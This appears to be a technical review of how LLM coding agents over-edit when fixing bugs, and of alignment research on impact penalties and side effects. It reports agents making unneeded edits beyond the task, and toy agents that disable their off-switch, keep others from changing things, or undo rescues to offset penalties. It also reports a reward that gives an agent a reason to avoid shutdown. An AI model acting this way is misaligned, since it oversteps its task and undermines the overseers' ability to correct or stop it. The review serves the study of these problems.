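| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

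The three-line limit looks excellent on this benchmark, where no fix needs more than two lines. If a fault needed a ten-line fix, the model would have to either break the limit or write a patch that is too narrow.

### Why the repository evidence looks different

Luo and colleagues found nothing like this in their 28 repository systems, and concluded that asking for a small patch barely affects its size.

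The two results are compatible, because Zhu and colleagues changed only the instruction, while Luo and colleagues compared different systems. Suppose system A has no instruction to keep patches small and changes twice as many lines as the developers did. System B changes four times as many lines as the developers, so its creators add the instruction, which reduces that to three times as many. Comparing A with B would suggest that asking for small patches makes them larger, although the instruction removed a quarter of B's changed lines.

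So the controlled experiment is much better evidence of the instruction's effect, though only for short functions repaired in a single reply. An agent in a repository reads a long prompt, many files and the output of its own tests, so one clause may have less effect there. Running the same agent on the same repository tasks with and without the clause would test this. Goel and colleagues registered a prediction about preservation prompts but postponed the runs.

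Nor does an instruction guarantee small edits. In Chai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.1-Codex over-edited heavily despite having one.

### When the instruction costs repairs

Pressing harder for small edits can leave more bugs unfixed. Stoica and colleagues started with an already strict prompt that warned the model it would lose points for every line it changed. They then used an automatic optimiser, GEPA, to rewrite it. GEPA tests a prompt on sample bugs, has a language model criticise the results and propose a revision, and keeps the prompts that score well. A failed fix scored zero, and a working fix was scored on how much of the original code it kept compared with the human fix.

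The table shows GPT-5.1's results with each prompt. As before, a value below 1 means the model kept less of the failed attempt than the person did.

| Similarity of the person's fix | Attempts | Code kept: strict prompt | Code kept: optimised prompt | Fixed: strict prompt | Fixed: optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 60 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 83% | 77% |
| 70–80% | 66 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 91% | 91% |
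| 80–90% | 115 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 86% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 115 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 95% | 90% |

Over all 356 attempts, the optimised prompt fixed about 20 fewer. Stoica and colleagues suspect that its many rules about minimising changes distracted the model from the bug. The optimiser had also worked with GPT-5 nano, and its prompt may not suit a stronger model. (It didn't do much for GPT-5 nano either, which kept less code with it in three of the four groups.)

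In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the instruction raised the pass rate, probably because the starting prompt did not mention preservation and the fixes were tiny. Stoica and colleagues added pressure for minimal edits to a prompt that already had plenty, and they tested it on bugs whose fixes often need more than a couple of lines. They suggest demanding minimal edits only when the necessary change is small. This is sensible, but the size of the fix is seldom clear until the agent has found the fault.

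### A reward that subtracts the excess

A prompt has to be repeated for every task, whereas training can make small edits the model's default. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the excess edit distance $E(M)$ of a repair $M$ from its reward:

$$r(M)=\begin{cases}0.1-E(M) & \text{if the repair passes the tests}\\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

A passing repair with an excess of 0.05, or about five unneeded tokens in the 100-token function, earns 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. A passing repair with an excess of 0.35, or about 55 unneeded tokens, earns 0.1 − 0.35 = −0.25, which is less than the −0.2 for a repair that doesn't work at all. A passing repair also earns −0.2 when its excess is 0.3.

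The consequences depend on the other attempts at the same bug. Suppose three of a model's four attempts fail and the fourth is a working rewrite with an excess of 0.35. The average reward is −0.2125. The failures score slightly above that average and the rewrite scores below it, so training makes the only working repair less likely.

That is a strange lesson to teach, and it could do damage on hard bugs. The reward can also penalise a good repair for differing from the known fix, like the valid alternatives in Zhu and colleagues' audit. In the experiments, the model still passed more tasks with this reward than with tests alone, but the bugs were small, and most groups presumably contained at least one compact repair.

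Adding a further penalty for complexity raised the excess from 0.050 to 0.151 and even increased the added complexity. Zhu and colleagues think the complexity measure is too coarse for one-token bugs.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement training

Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of teaching the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to edit less:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the known minimal repairs.
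- Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own work. The model writes eight repairs per program, and training uses the three smallest that pass.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the smallest passing repair more likely and the largest less likely.
- Reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts per program and the reward above.

They tested each version on the kinds of damage it had trained on and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `break` with `continue` or `any` with `all`. They also ran LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, to check whether training had harmed general coding ability. The untrained model scored 32.6%.

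| Training | Familiar damage: passed | Familiar damage: excess | New damage: passed | New damage: excess | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known repairs | 93.2% | 0.002 | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 0.100 | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference (DPO) | 75.2% | 0.021 | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 0.046 | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

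A model trained on known repairs does almost perfectly on the kinds of damage it saw in training, but fewer than half of its repairs pass on other kinds. It seems to have learned to reverse a short list of alterations. The tiny amount of unneeded editing measured on new damage is misleading, because the measure covers only the repairs that passed.

Models given preference training still made correct repairs on types of damage they hadn't been trained on, but most of the reduction in unneeded edits disappeared, with excess editing rising from 0.021 to 0.092. Reinforcement learning kept edits nearly as small on new damage as on familiar damage, and it was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score. Its advantage doesn't come from seeing more attempts per program, since the result held with eight attempts per program.

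The training takes fairly little compute. A run of 100 steps took about three hours on eight GPUs. Training only a set of added parameters gave an excess of 0.051 at the largest size tried, almost the same as training the whole model.

Zhu and colleagues tested the models, which had been trained only on damaged Python code, on real bugs, which are harder. They used bugs confined to a single method from Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java projects.

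| Model | Bugs fixed | Tokens edited | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 7.4% | 51.9 | 0.114 |
| 4 billion parameters, after | 7.0% | 35.3 | 0.060 |
| 14 billion parameters, before training | 14.9% | 40.3 | 0.105 |
| 14 billion parameters, after | 14.5% | 34.5 | 0.074 |

The preference for small edits carried over to another language and to bugs that people had introduced. But both models fix so few of these bugs that the edit sizes come from a small and probably easy subset.

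### PRepair and PAFT

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, avoid the problem of rewarding a failure above a working rewrite. They sample a group of repairs for each bug and apply an edit penalty only if enough of the group passes:

$$R_i=\begin{cases}1-T\,\beta\,P_i & \text{if repair } i \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

$T$ is 1 when the group's success rate reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. $P_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for repairs that edit more than the other passing repairs in the group. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. As long as $\beta$ is no more than 1, a working repair always earns a higher reward than a failed one. If three of four attempts pass, with edit costs of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, then a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives them rewards of about 0.84, 0.84 and 0.60. If only one attempt passes, it can earn the full reward of 1 however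 long it is. Calculating the reward doesn't require a known fix, because the repairs are compared only with one another.

Ke and colleagues also found that rewarding a model only for passing tests makes over-editing worse, a question that Zhu and colleagues' comparison of rewards left open. As they trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with this reward, correctness improved, but the edits grew until the number of edited lines exceeded 60% of the program's length. The table shows results for the model with 7 billion parameters. A "small fix" passes the tests and edits no more lines than the reference repair. Verilog is a language for designing computer chips.

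| Model | Python: passed | Python: small fix | Verilog: passed | Verilog: small fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Untrained, asked for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained on tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with the edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Tests-only training did create over-editing in these models, which strengthens the case that rewards are a cause. The rough estimates from Zhu and colleagues' data suggested little change, so the effect may depend on the model and the tasks. The near-perfect Verilog result with the penalty probably overstates how well the method works, because the training and test bugs came from the same source and were all planted by a model.

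The prompt had little effect on this model but a large effect on GPT-4. Asking GPT-4 for minimal changes to Verilog raised its share of small fixes from 2.3% to 22.1% but cut its pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0%.

Supervised training can also be made to care about preservation. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, line up each faulty program with its fixed version and mark the tokens that appear in both. Getting a marked token wrong then costs the model more during training:

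$$L=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the model's error on token $t$ of the fixed program, and $w_t$ is above 1 for tokens the model should copy and 1 for the rest. On two sets of Java bugs, the share of bugs fixed at the first attempt rose by up to 65.6% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, while the average edit shrank by up to 32.6%. More bugs were fixed even though this weighting makes the fix itself count for less in training. With a weight of 2, the single corrected token in a 100-token function falls from 1/100 of the total weight to 1/199.

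In one of the bugs, a loop over command-line options stops at the first one that isn't switched on, because the code has `break` where it should have `continue`. Before fine-tuning, the model rewrote the condition, moved a statement and failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, it fixed the loop but also added a check for empty values. After PAFT, it only changed `break` to `continue`.

Besides putting extra weight on copied tokens, Yang and colleagues trained the model to predict the prompt as well as the answer, and they ordered the examples from small edits to large ones. Their main comparison therefore doesn't show how much the extra weight contributed.

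Neither method has been shown to produce an agent that can handle large projects. Luo and colleagues tested PRepair on 500 repository tasks, and it solved between 49 and 102 fewer than the four systems they compared it with, which run on large commercial models. Teams that only rent access to those models can't add an edit penalty to the training themselves, though the companies that train them could.

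### A second model that shortens the patch

A team in that position can still clean up the patch afterwards with RECAP, a tool built by Luo and colleagues. A small program collects the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch from whatever system produced the patch. A second model, Qwen-3.5-27B in the main experiments, then writes a shorter version.

To train RECAP's model, Luo and colleagues needed pairs of long and short patches for the same problem, which are rare. They made most of the pairs by using a language model to pick out developers' patches that were already concise, then having GPT-5.2 pad them with needless helpers, rewritten functions, case-by-case checks and similar additions. The model learned to recover the original patch from the padded one. They also added 1,227 pairs of contest-style solutions and 533 examples from a dataset whose builders had merged separate commits,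 so that each example combines a fix with unrelated changes.

RECAP rewrites code as well as deleting lines. In one case, a patch handled four security settings with four nearly identical `if` blocks, and RECAP replaced them with one loop.

The table shows what happened when RECAP rewrote every patch from four systems.

| System | Working patches before | Broken by RECAP | Failed before, work after | Lines changed relative to developers |
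|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 27 | 31 | +18% before, −10% after |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 19 | 43 | +691% before, +25% after |
| Moatless | 354 | 28 | 24 | +133% before, +5% after |
| OpenHands | 359 | 19 | 23 | +127% before, −3% after |

Luo and colleagues stress that the number of solved tasks stayed level or rose in three of the four systems. But RECAP broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches, or 7%, which it offset by repairing 121 failing ones. Luo and colleagues see these repairs as evidence that the extra code had been causing failures. Some of the gains may instead come from RECAP getting a second attempt at the bug, since it also reads the issue and the code. If a maintainer's patch already works, using RECAP carries a 7% risk of breaking it and can't make it more correct.

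RECAP has two optional safeguards. In the first, a language model judges which patches are safe to shorten. This reduced the number of broken patches from 93 to 74. In the second, RECAP keeps its version only if the tests pass and otherwise returns the original. No working patch broke in that mode, and the four systems solved 23 to 42 more tasks. However, the same tests appear to have both approved and graded the patches, so this result shows what RECAP could do with perfect tests.

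Training in two stages was essential. When the model shortened patches from a prompt alone, without any training, an average of 293 tasks remained solved. Supervised training made the patches shorter but lowered the figure to 276. Preference training then raised it to 332. Luo and colleagues say the model had been cutting too much and that this last stage taught it to cut less. But the examples it learned to reject were longer than the developers' patches, so it is not clear why they would have taught it that. The improvement may have come from practice in preferring real developers' patches.

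RECAP may also remove too much. Its shortened patches averaged 40% fewer net lines (added minus deleted) than the developers' patches. Developers include a good deal of code that the tests don't require, and RECAP may be removing similar code from the agents' patches. SWE-agent's patches went from touching 38% more files than the developers' patches to touching 2% fewer, which suggests that RECAP also removed tests the agent had written.

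### Self-audit and test-based pruning

Goel and colleagues tried two clean-up methods that need no specially trained model. In a self-audit, the model sees its finished patch and the issue, has to justify each block of changes, and drops those it can't justify. It has no tools, so it cannot run anything. (Where the original model was unavailable, a close relative did the audit.)

Pruning relies on tests instead. Like delta debugging, it undoes one piece of code at a time and leaves that piece out if the tests still pass, but it never removes the last piece. Goel and colleagues used the agent's own tests and the project's existing regression tests, because the benchmark's full grading tests would not exist in real use.

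They judged both methods by their stronger standard, which also counts a piece as needed if it matches the developers' behaviour.

| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code pieces removed | 1,238 of 13,729 | 863 of 5,060 |
| Share of removed pieces that were unneeded (precision) | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of unneeded pieces removed (recall) | 35.5% | 67.3% |
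| Patches broken | 1.8% | 10.9% |

Pruning removes nearly twice as much of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it deletes was needed. Neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests cover the behaviour of most of the pieces deleted by mistake. Suppose an agent has to make a price reader accept both "1,200" and "-1,200", and it handles them in separate pieces of code but tests only the first. Pruning would remove the code that handles "-1,200".

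The 10.9% understates the risk of pruning because it includes patches that pruning never touches. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had only a single piece of code and so were left alone. The broken patches must all be among the other 1,027, about a quarter of which stopped working. In the self-audit, at most about 7% of the 1,540 patches from which the models removed anything stopped working.

Pruning also can't run on most patches. In 3,777 of the 6,724 that Goel and colleagues considered, the agent had left no separate test command to reuse, and in another 450 the command failed on the finished patch. When pruning relied on the project's regression tests alone, without the agent's tests, precision on the same 2,495 patches fell to 22.0%, because old tests don't check the new behaviour.

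The self-audit shows that models can recognise some of their own unneeded edits, though they apparently don't fully apply this ability while writing the fix. Among pieces the grading tests don't require, they dropped 40.5% of those that introduced behaviour absent from the developers' version, but only 14.7% of those that matched it. They dropped 2.6% of the pieces the tests require.

Requiring both methods to agree before deleting anything raised precision to 67.7%, barely above the audit alone, and lowered recall to 27.1%. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed had almost no effect, because it had already written most of the unneeded code. When Goel and colleagues pruned with their stronger standard as the test, 99.8% of the patches still passed after all the unneeded pieces were removed at once. Pruning is therefore limited by the available tests, not by removing pieces one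 by one.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it removes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | One clause in the prompt | Some rewriting and extra checks, before the model writes them | Strict versions can cost repairs, and the effect on repository agents is uncertain |
| Training with an edit penalty | Access to the model's weights, tests and thousands of faulty programs | Much of the habit of over-editing, at least on single functions | A badly set penalty can favour failure or punish valid alternatives |
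| RECAP | The patch, the issue, the code and a second trained model | Most of the extra lines, partly by rewriting | Broke 7% of working patches when used on everything |
| Self-audit | The patch, the issue and one more request to the model | About a third of the unneeded code | Misses the rest |
| Pruning | Tests that run reliably and cover the wanted behaviour | About two thirds of the unneeded code | Deletes whatever the tests don't check |

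For users of commercial agents, a mild instruction to make few changes is the natural first step. It takes little effort, and on small bugs it usually made repairs more reliable as well as shorter. The instruction should say that new tests are welcome, since a model could otherwise leave them out to keep its changes few. Telling the agent that it may leave the code unchanged addresses a different problem, which is unneeded edits to code that is already correct.

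The self-audit is more useful for showing reviewers where to look first than for deleting code automatically, because only about two in three of the pieces it flags are unneeded. Pruning can also guide review where a project has good tests. If removing a piece of code makes no test fail, either the code is surplus or a test is missing, and the maintainer can tell which.

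## How alignment research defines low impact and side effects

The edit penalties that Zhu's and Ke's teams added to a coding model's reward are a version of an older idea from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers use the term "side effects" for changes that a task does not require, and they have looked for a general penalty on them, called an impact penalty. Most of their experiments use simple agents in small simulated worlds.

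*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the walls or electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything at risk. An agent whose reward depends on only one goal may cause a lot of damage for a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the current state of the world may already reflect what people want.

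A puzzle from a 2017 collection of test environments by Leike and colleagues shows the problem on a small grid. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it to the right, where it can still be moved. The agent earns a reward for reaching the goal and loses a point for each move, so without an impact penalty it pushes the box into the corner.

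### A world in which the AI was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, were thinking of far more powerful systems. A goal such as "make paperclips" is compatible with taking over the Earth to make more of them. They propose giving the system the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on $u$ that is fairly easy to reach, so that the system cannot justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain on the task.

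To define $R$, they compare the world where someone has switched the system on ($X$) with the world where it stayed off ($\neg X$). Comparing the two atom by atom is useless, because any action moves some atoms. They instead describe the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their definitions of impact is

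$$R=\max_w |P(V_w \mid X)-P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

where $V_w$ is one combination of values for all the measurements. If switching the system on raises the probability of one combination from 20% to 21%, and changes no other by more, then $R$ is 0.01.

Measuring impact with probabilities doesn't count accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the system makes breakfast for a fickle voter, whose mood then decides a very close election. The result matters, but any small event could have changed it, so Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count the breakfast as high impact.

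This definition does not distinguish the permanent move of the box from the others. If the box's position is one of the measurements, and the box would certainly have stayed put without the agent, then pushing it anywhere gives $R$ its maximum value of 1.

A system with low impact may also be useless. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's answers to this problem uses the example of an asteroid that people want to deflect with a laser. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical, each on the assumption that the other is off. If the other were off, the laser would miss, so each AI can give the correct number and still count its impact as low. When people use both numbers, the laser hits the asteroid. This works only if neither AI can find out that the other is running.

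### Relative reachability

Later proposals share a common form. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s$ is the actual state of the world, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far apart they are and $\beta$ is the weight. A state is a complete arrangement of the agent and everything around it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure $d$ by what the agent can still bring about. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

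$$\text{reach}(x,y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x,y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x,y)$ is the number of steps from $x$ to $y$ under the plan $\pi$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or 0.729. With $\gamma$ at 1, distance doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability of ever getting there.

A simple penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. It fails on the box puzzle, because after pushing the box right, the agent can push it back but ends up on the other side of it. The exact starting arrangement is gone, so both routes receive the full penalty and the agent chooses the corner. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

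$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\max\big(\text{reach}(s',y)-\text{reach}(s,y),\,0\big)$$

Suppose the room allows ten arrangements and $\gamma$ is 1. The counts below are invented.

| What the agent does | Arrangements it can still reach | Penalty for losing the start | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes it right | 8 | 1 | 0.2 |
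| Pushes it into the corner | 3 | 1 | 0.7 |

Krakovna and colleagues' experiments match this calculation. The agent took the safe route with relative reachability, for every baseline they used, but always used the corner with the simpler penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace individual states with goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them:

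$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is now the task reward. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could expect to collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

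With three auxiliary goals and invented values, the box puzzle looks like this:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push right | Push into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Goal 2 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Goal 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Total absolute change | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Divided by 24 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the setting in Turner and colleagues' experiments, pushing right costs about 0.06 and the corner costs 0.50.

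The corner makes the third goal easier, and that change also adds to the penalty. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because an agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the off-switch greatly increases what it can achieve. If only losses counted, disabling the switch would add nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from making changes that people want.

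Random goals are surprisingly useful. Turner and colleagues suggest this is because serious damage interferes with many goals at once, probably including the ones the designer forgot to specify. Five random reward functions were enough in their version of the box puzzle.

### Future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna's team derived a similar measure from one assumption, that the agent will later receive another, unknown task in the same place. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the agent a bonus for staying able to do that task:

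$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, which is to reach a particular state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach that state from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends. Before then it is $1-\gamma$, which represents the chance that the task ends now. If each of the ten arrangements is equally likely to be the next goal and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the sum is about 0.8 after pushing the box right and 0.3 after pushing it into the corner. The gap of 0.5 is the same as with relative reachability.

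The bonus creates a new problem when other people use the room. If somebody is about to take the box away, the agent can keep more future tasks open by stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and pay the bonus only once both agents could have reached the goal:

$$V_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\right]$$

If the box would have been lost anyway, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, so saving the box earns no bonus. For worlds without chance events, they prove that no behaviour earns more of this bonus than doing nothing, and that the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

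They tested the idea in small grids. The table gives the average number of unwanted actions per attempt. "Sushi" is a dish on a conveyor belt that a person is waiting to eat, and the last two grids have several boxes that the agent can trap while collecting coins.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
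| Future tasks, without the second agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with the second agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the grid with three boxes. The neural network could handle that grid, but it failed to prevent about a third of the side effects.

### Which baseline?

All these measures compare the agent's world with another one, and a poor choice of comparison can lead to behaviour worse than the side effects the measure is meant to prevent. This can happen, for example, when the box is on a conveyor belt.

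Suppose first that a person is waiting at the end of the belt to collect the box. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for the loss of the box even though the person takes it, so the agent has a reason to push it off the belt. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that such an agent would resist change from any source. In the 2018 experiments, agents with this baseline and either relative reachability or AUP took the sushi away from the hungry customer.

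Comparing against a world where the agent did nothing from the start solves this, because the person would have collected the box anyway. But suppose the box will fall off the end of the belt and break, and the agent's task is to rescue it. In the comparison world the box is broken, so every step with an intact box adds to the penalty. If the rescue earns 50 points and the penalty is 1 point per step for 20 steps, leaving the box safe earns 30 points overall. Putting it back on the belt, where it breaks two steps later, earns about 48. Researchers call this offsetting, and Krakovna and colleagues observed it in an agent that rescued a vase and then returned it to the belt.

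Turner and colleagues address this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The agent then receives a penalty for the rescue once, when it happens, and gains nothing by reversing it.

This baseline can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a box on the belt, the box is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the break. The usual remedy is to simulate what follows if the agent acts and if it doesn't, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both cases, and compare the results.

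Even that is not enough when the agent should undo something. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The simulation predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty for it upon opening the door. Closing the door does not remove the penalty, so the agent leaves it open.

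Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was the goal of the task. Saving the box was the goal, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. Krakovna and colleagues suggest going back to the baseline of doing nothing from the start and rewarding the agent for every step on which the task remains done, so that putting the box back would lose reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that this reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Many tasks also have no clear finished state. Lindner and colleagues instead suggest working out which effects follow causally from reaching the goal and protecting only those from being undone, but they leave open how to do this for tasks without a goal state.

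Doing nothing can also be harmful. If a driver suddenly does nothing, the car will probably crash. According to the 2018 paper, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty when it is measured against a crash. A more cautious default, such as following the road, would work better, but someone has to define it for each kind of task.

In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared several agent designs on five small grids. One was the box puzzle with a crate. The other four tested whether the agent would bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

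| Design | Crate stays movable | Avoids the person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Vase stays rescued | Pallet gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, no action from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, counting losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
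| Relative reachability, no action from the start | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The table is better evidence about baselines than about the two measures. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The agents with penalties in the table could predict the results of their actions perfectly, but a version of AUP that had to learn by trial and error failed the off-switch test.

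### Why the weight matters

In the box puzzle, say the short route takes five moves, the safe route takes seven, and the goal is worth 50 points. Using the relative reachability penalties from the ten-arrangement example, and charging each only once, the totals are

$$\text{corner: } 45-0.7\beta, \qquad \text{right: } 43-0.2\beta, \qquad \text{do nothing: } 0$$

The agent takes the safe route for any weight between 4 and 215, so a suitable weight is easy to choose. If the goal is worth only 8 points, the totals become $3-0.7\beta$ and $1-0.2\beta$, and the agent takes the safe route only for weights between 4 and 5.

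| Weight β | Corner | Right | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −5.4 | −1.4 | Nothing |
| 6 | −1.2 | −0.2 | Nothing |
| 4.5 | −0.15 | 0.1 | Pushes the box right |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Pushes the box into the corner |

A designer who starts at 12 and keeps halving the weight until the agent does something useful will go from 6 to 3 and miss the safe range. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that with a powerful system, a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might be disastrous. There may be no safe weight if every useful action has a large impact.

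A large weight $\lambda$ can also stop an agent from finishing. In Turner and colleagues' 2019 grids, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode. After that the agent can earn no auxiliary reward, so every $Q_i$ falls to zero and the fraction in the AUP formula equals 1. Finishing is therefore worth $1-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is above 1, so the agent never finishes.

Krakovna's team set the weight differently in its two papers. In 2018, the team tried eight values and kept the one with the best score on a hidden measure that included side effects. That is fair for comparing baselines, but a designer who had such a measure could put it in the reward. In 2020, the team used the largest weight that still let the agent complete its task, a method that requires no list of side effects.

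### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test than grids with a few dozen states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent can walk around, create or destroy cells next to it, and push crates. Small disturbances can spread, and there are billions of possible states.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. In three, the agent earned reward for growing grey cells in marked areas, and in the fourth, it earned reward for removing red cells. The levels also contained fragile green patterns that the reward ignored. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Destroying one pattern typically added about 4 to the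 score.

Computing thousands of random goals was infeasible here, so the experiment used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to earn this reward and 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the result with that of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

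| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Grow cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Grow cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Grow cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

For comparison, Turner and colleagues also tested a cruder penalty on every difference from the starting grid. The agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent on the red-cell task and in the levels with extra green patterns, but it earned less reward. Little changes in those levels unless the agent changes it, so the penalty measures nearly the same thing as the side-effect score. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. It was also penalised for moving a crate even if it later put the crate back, whereas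 AUP hardly penalised this.

The results were again sensitive to the penalty weight. On the easy task, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, whereas in the small grids using more had worked better. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. In the main comparison, the agents faced the same levels they had trained on. When every attempt took place in a new level, side effects increased but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty.

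### Objections and replies

Lindner and colleagues argue that measuring the size of a change can't show whether the change is bad. They imagine an AI running a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. If one process gives off a kilogram of poison and another gives off ten kilograms of oxygen, the penalty favours the poison. Giving the penalty more or less weight doesn't help, since the AI either shuts the plant or still prefers the poison. A penalty on the size of changes would also discourage an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even at no cost.

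This objection applies less to relative reachability and AUP, because they measure lost options instead of mass, and poison probably destroys more options than oxygen does. Designers can also choose auxiliary goals that reflect what they care about. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases and to clean before giving it a bigger job, so that the penalty covers broken vases and messes. But the more carefully a designer has to choose these goals, the more the method resembles the list of forbidden effects it was supposed to replace.

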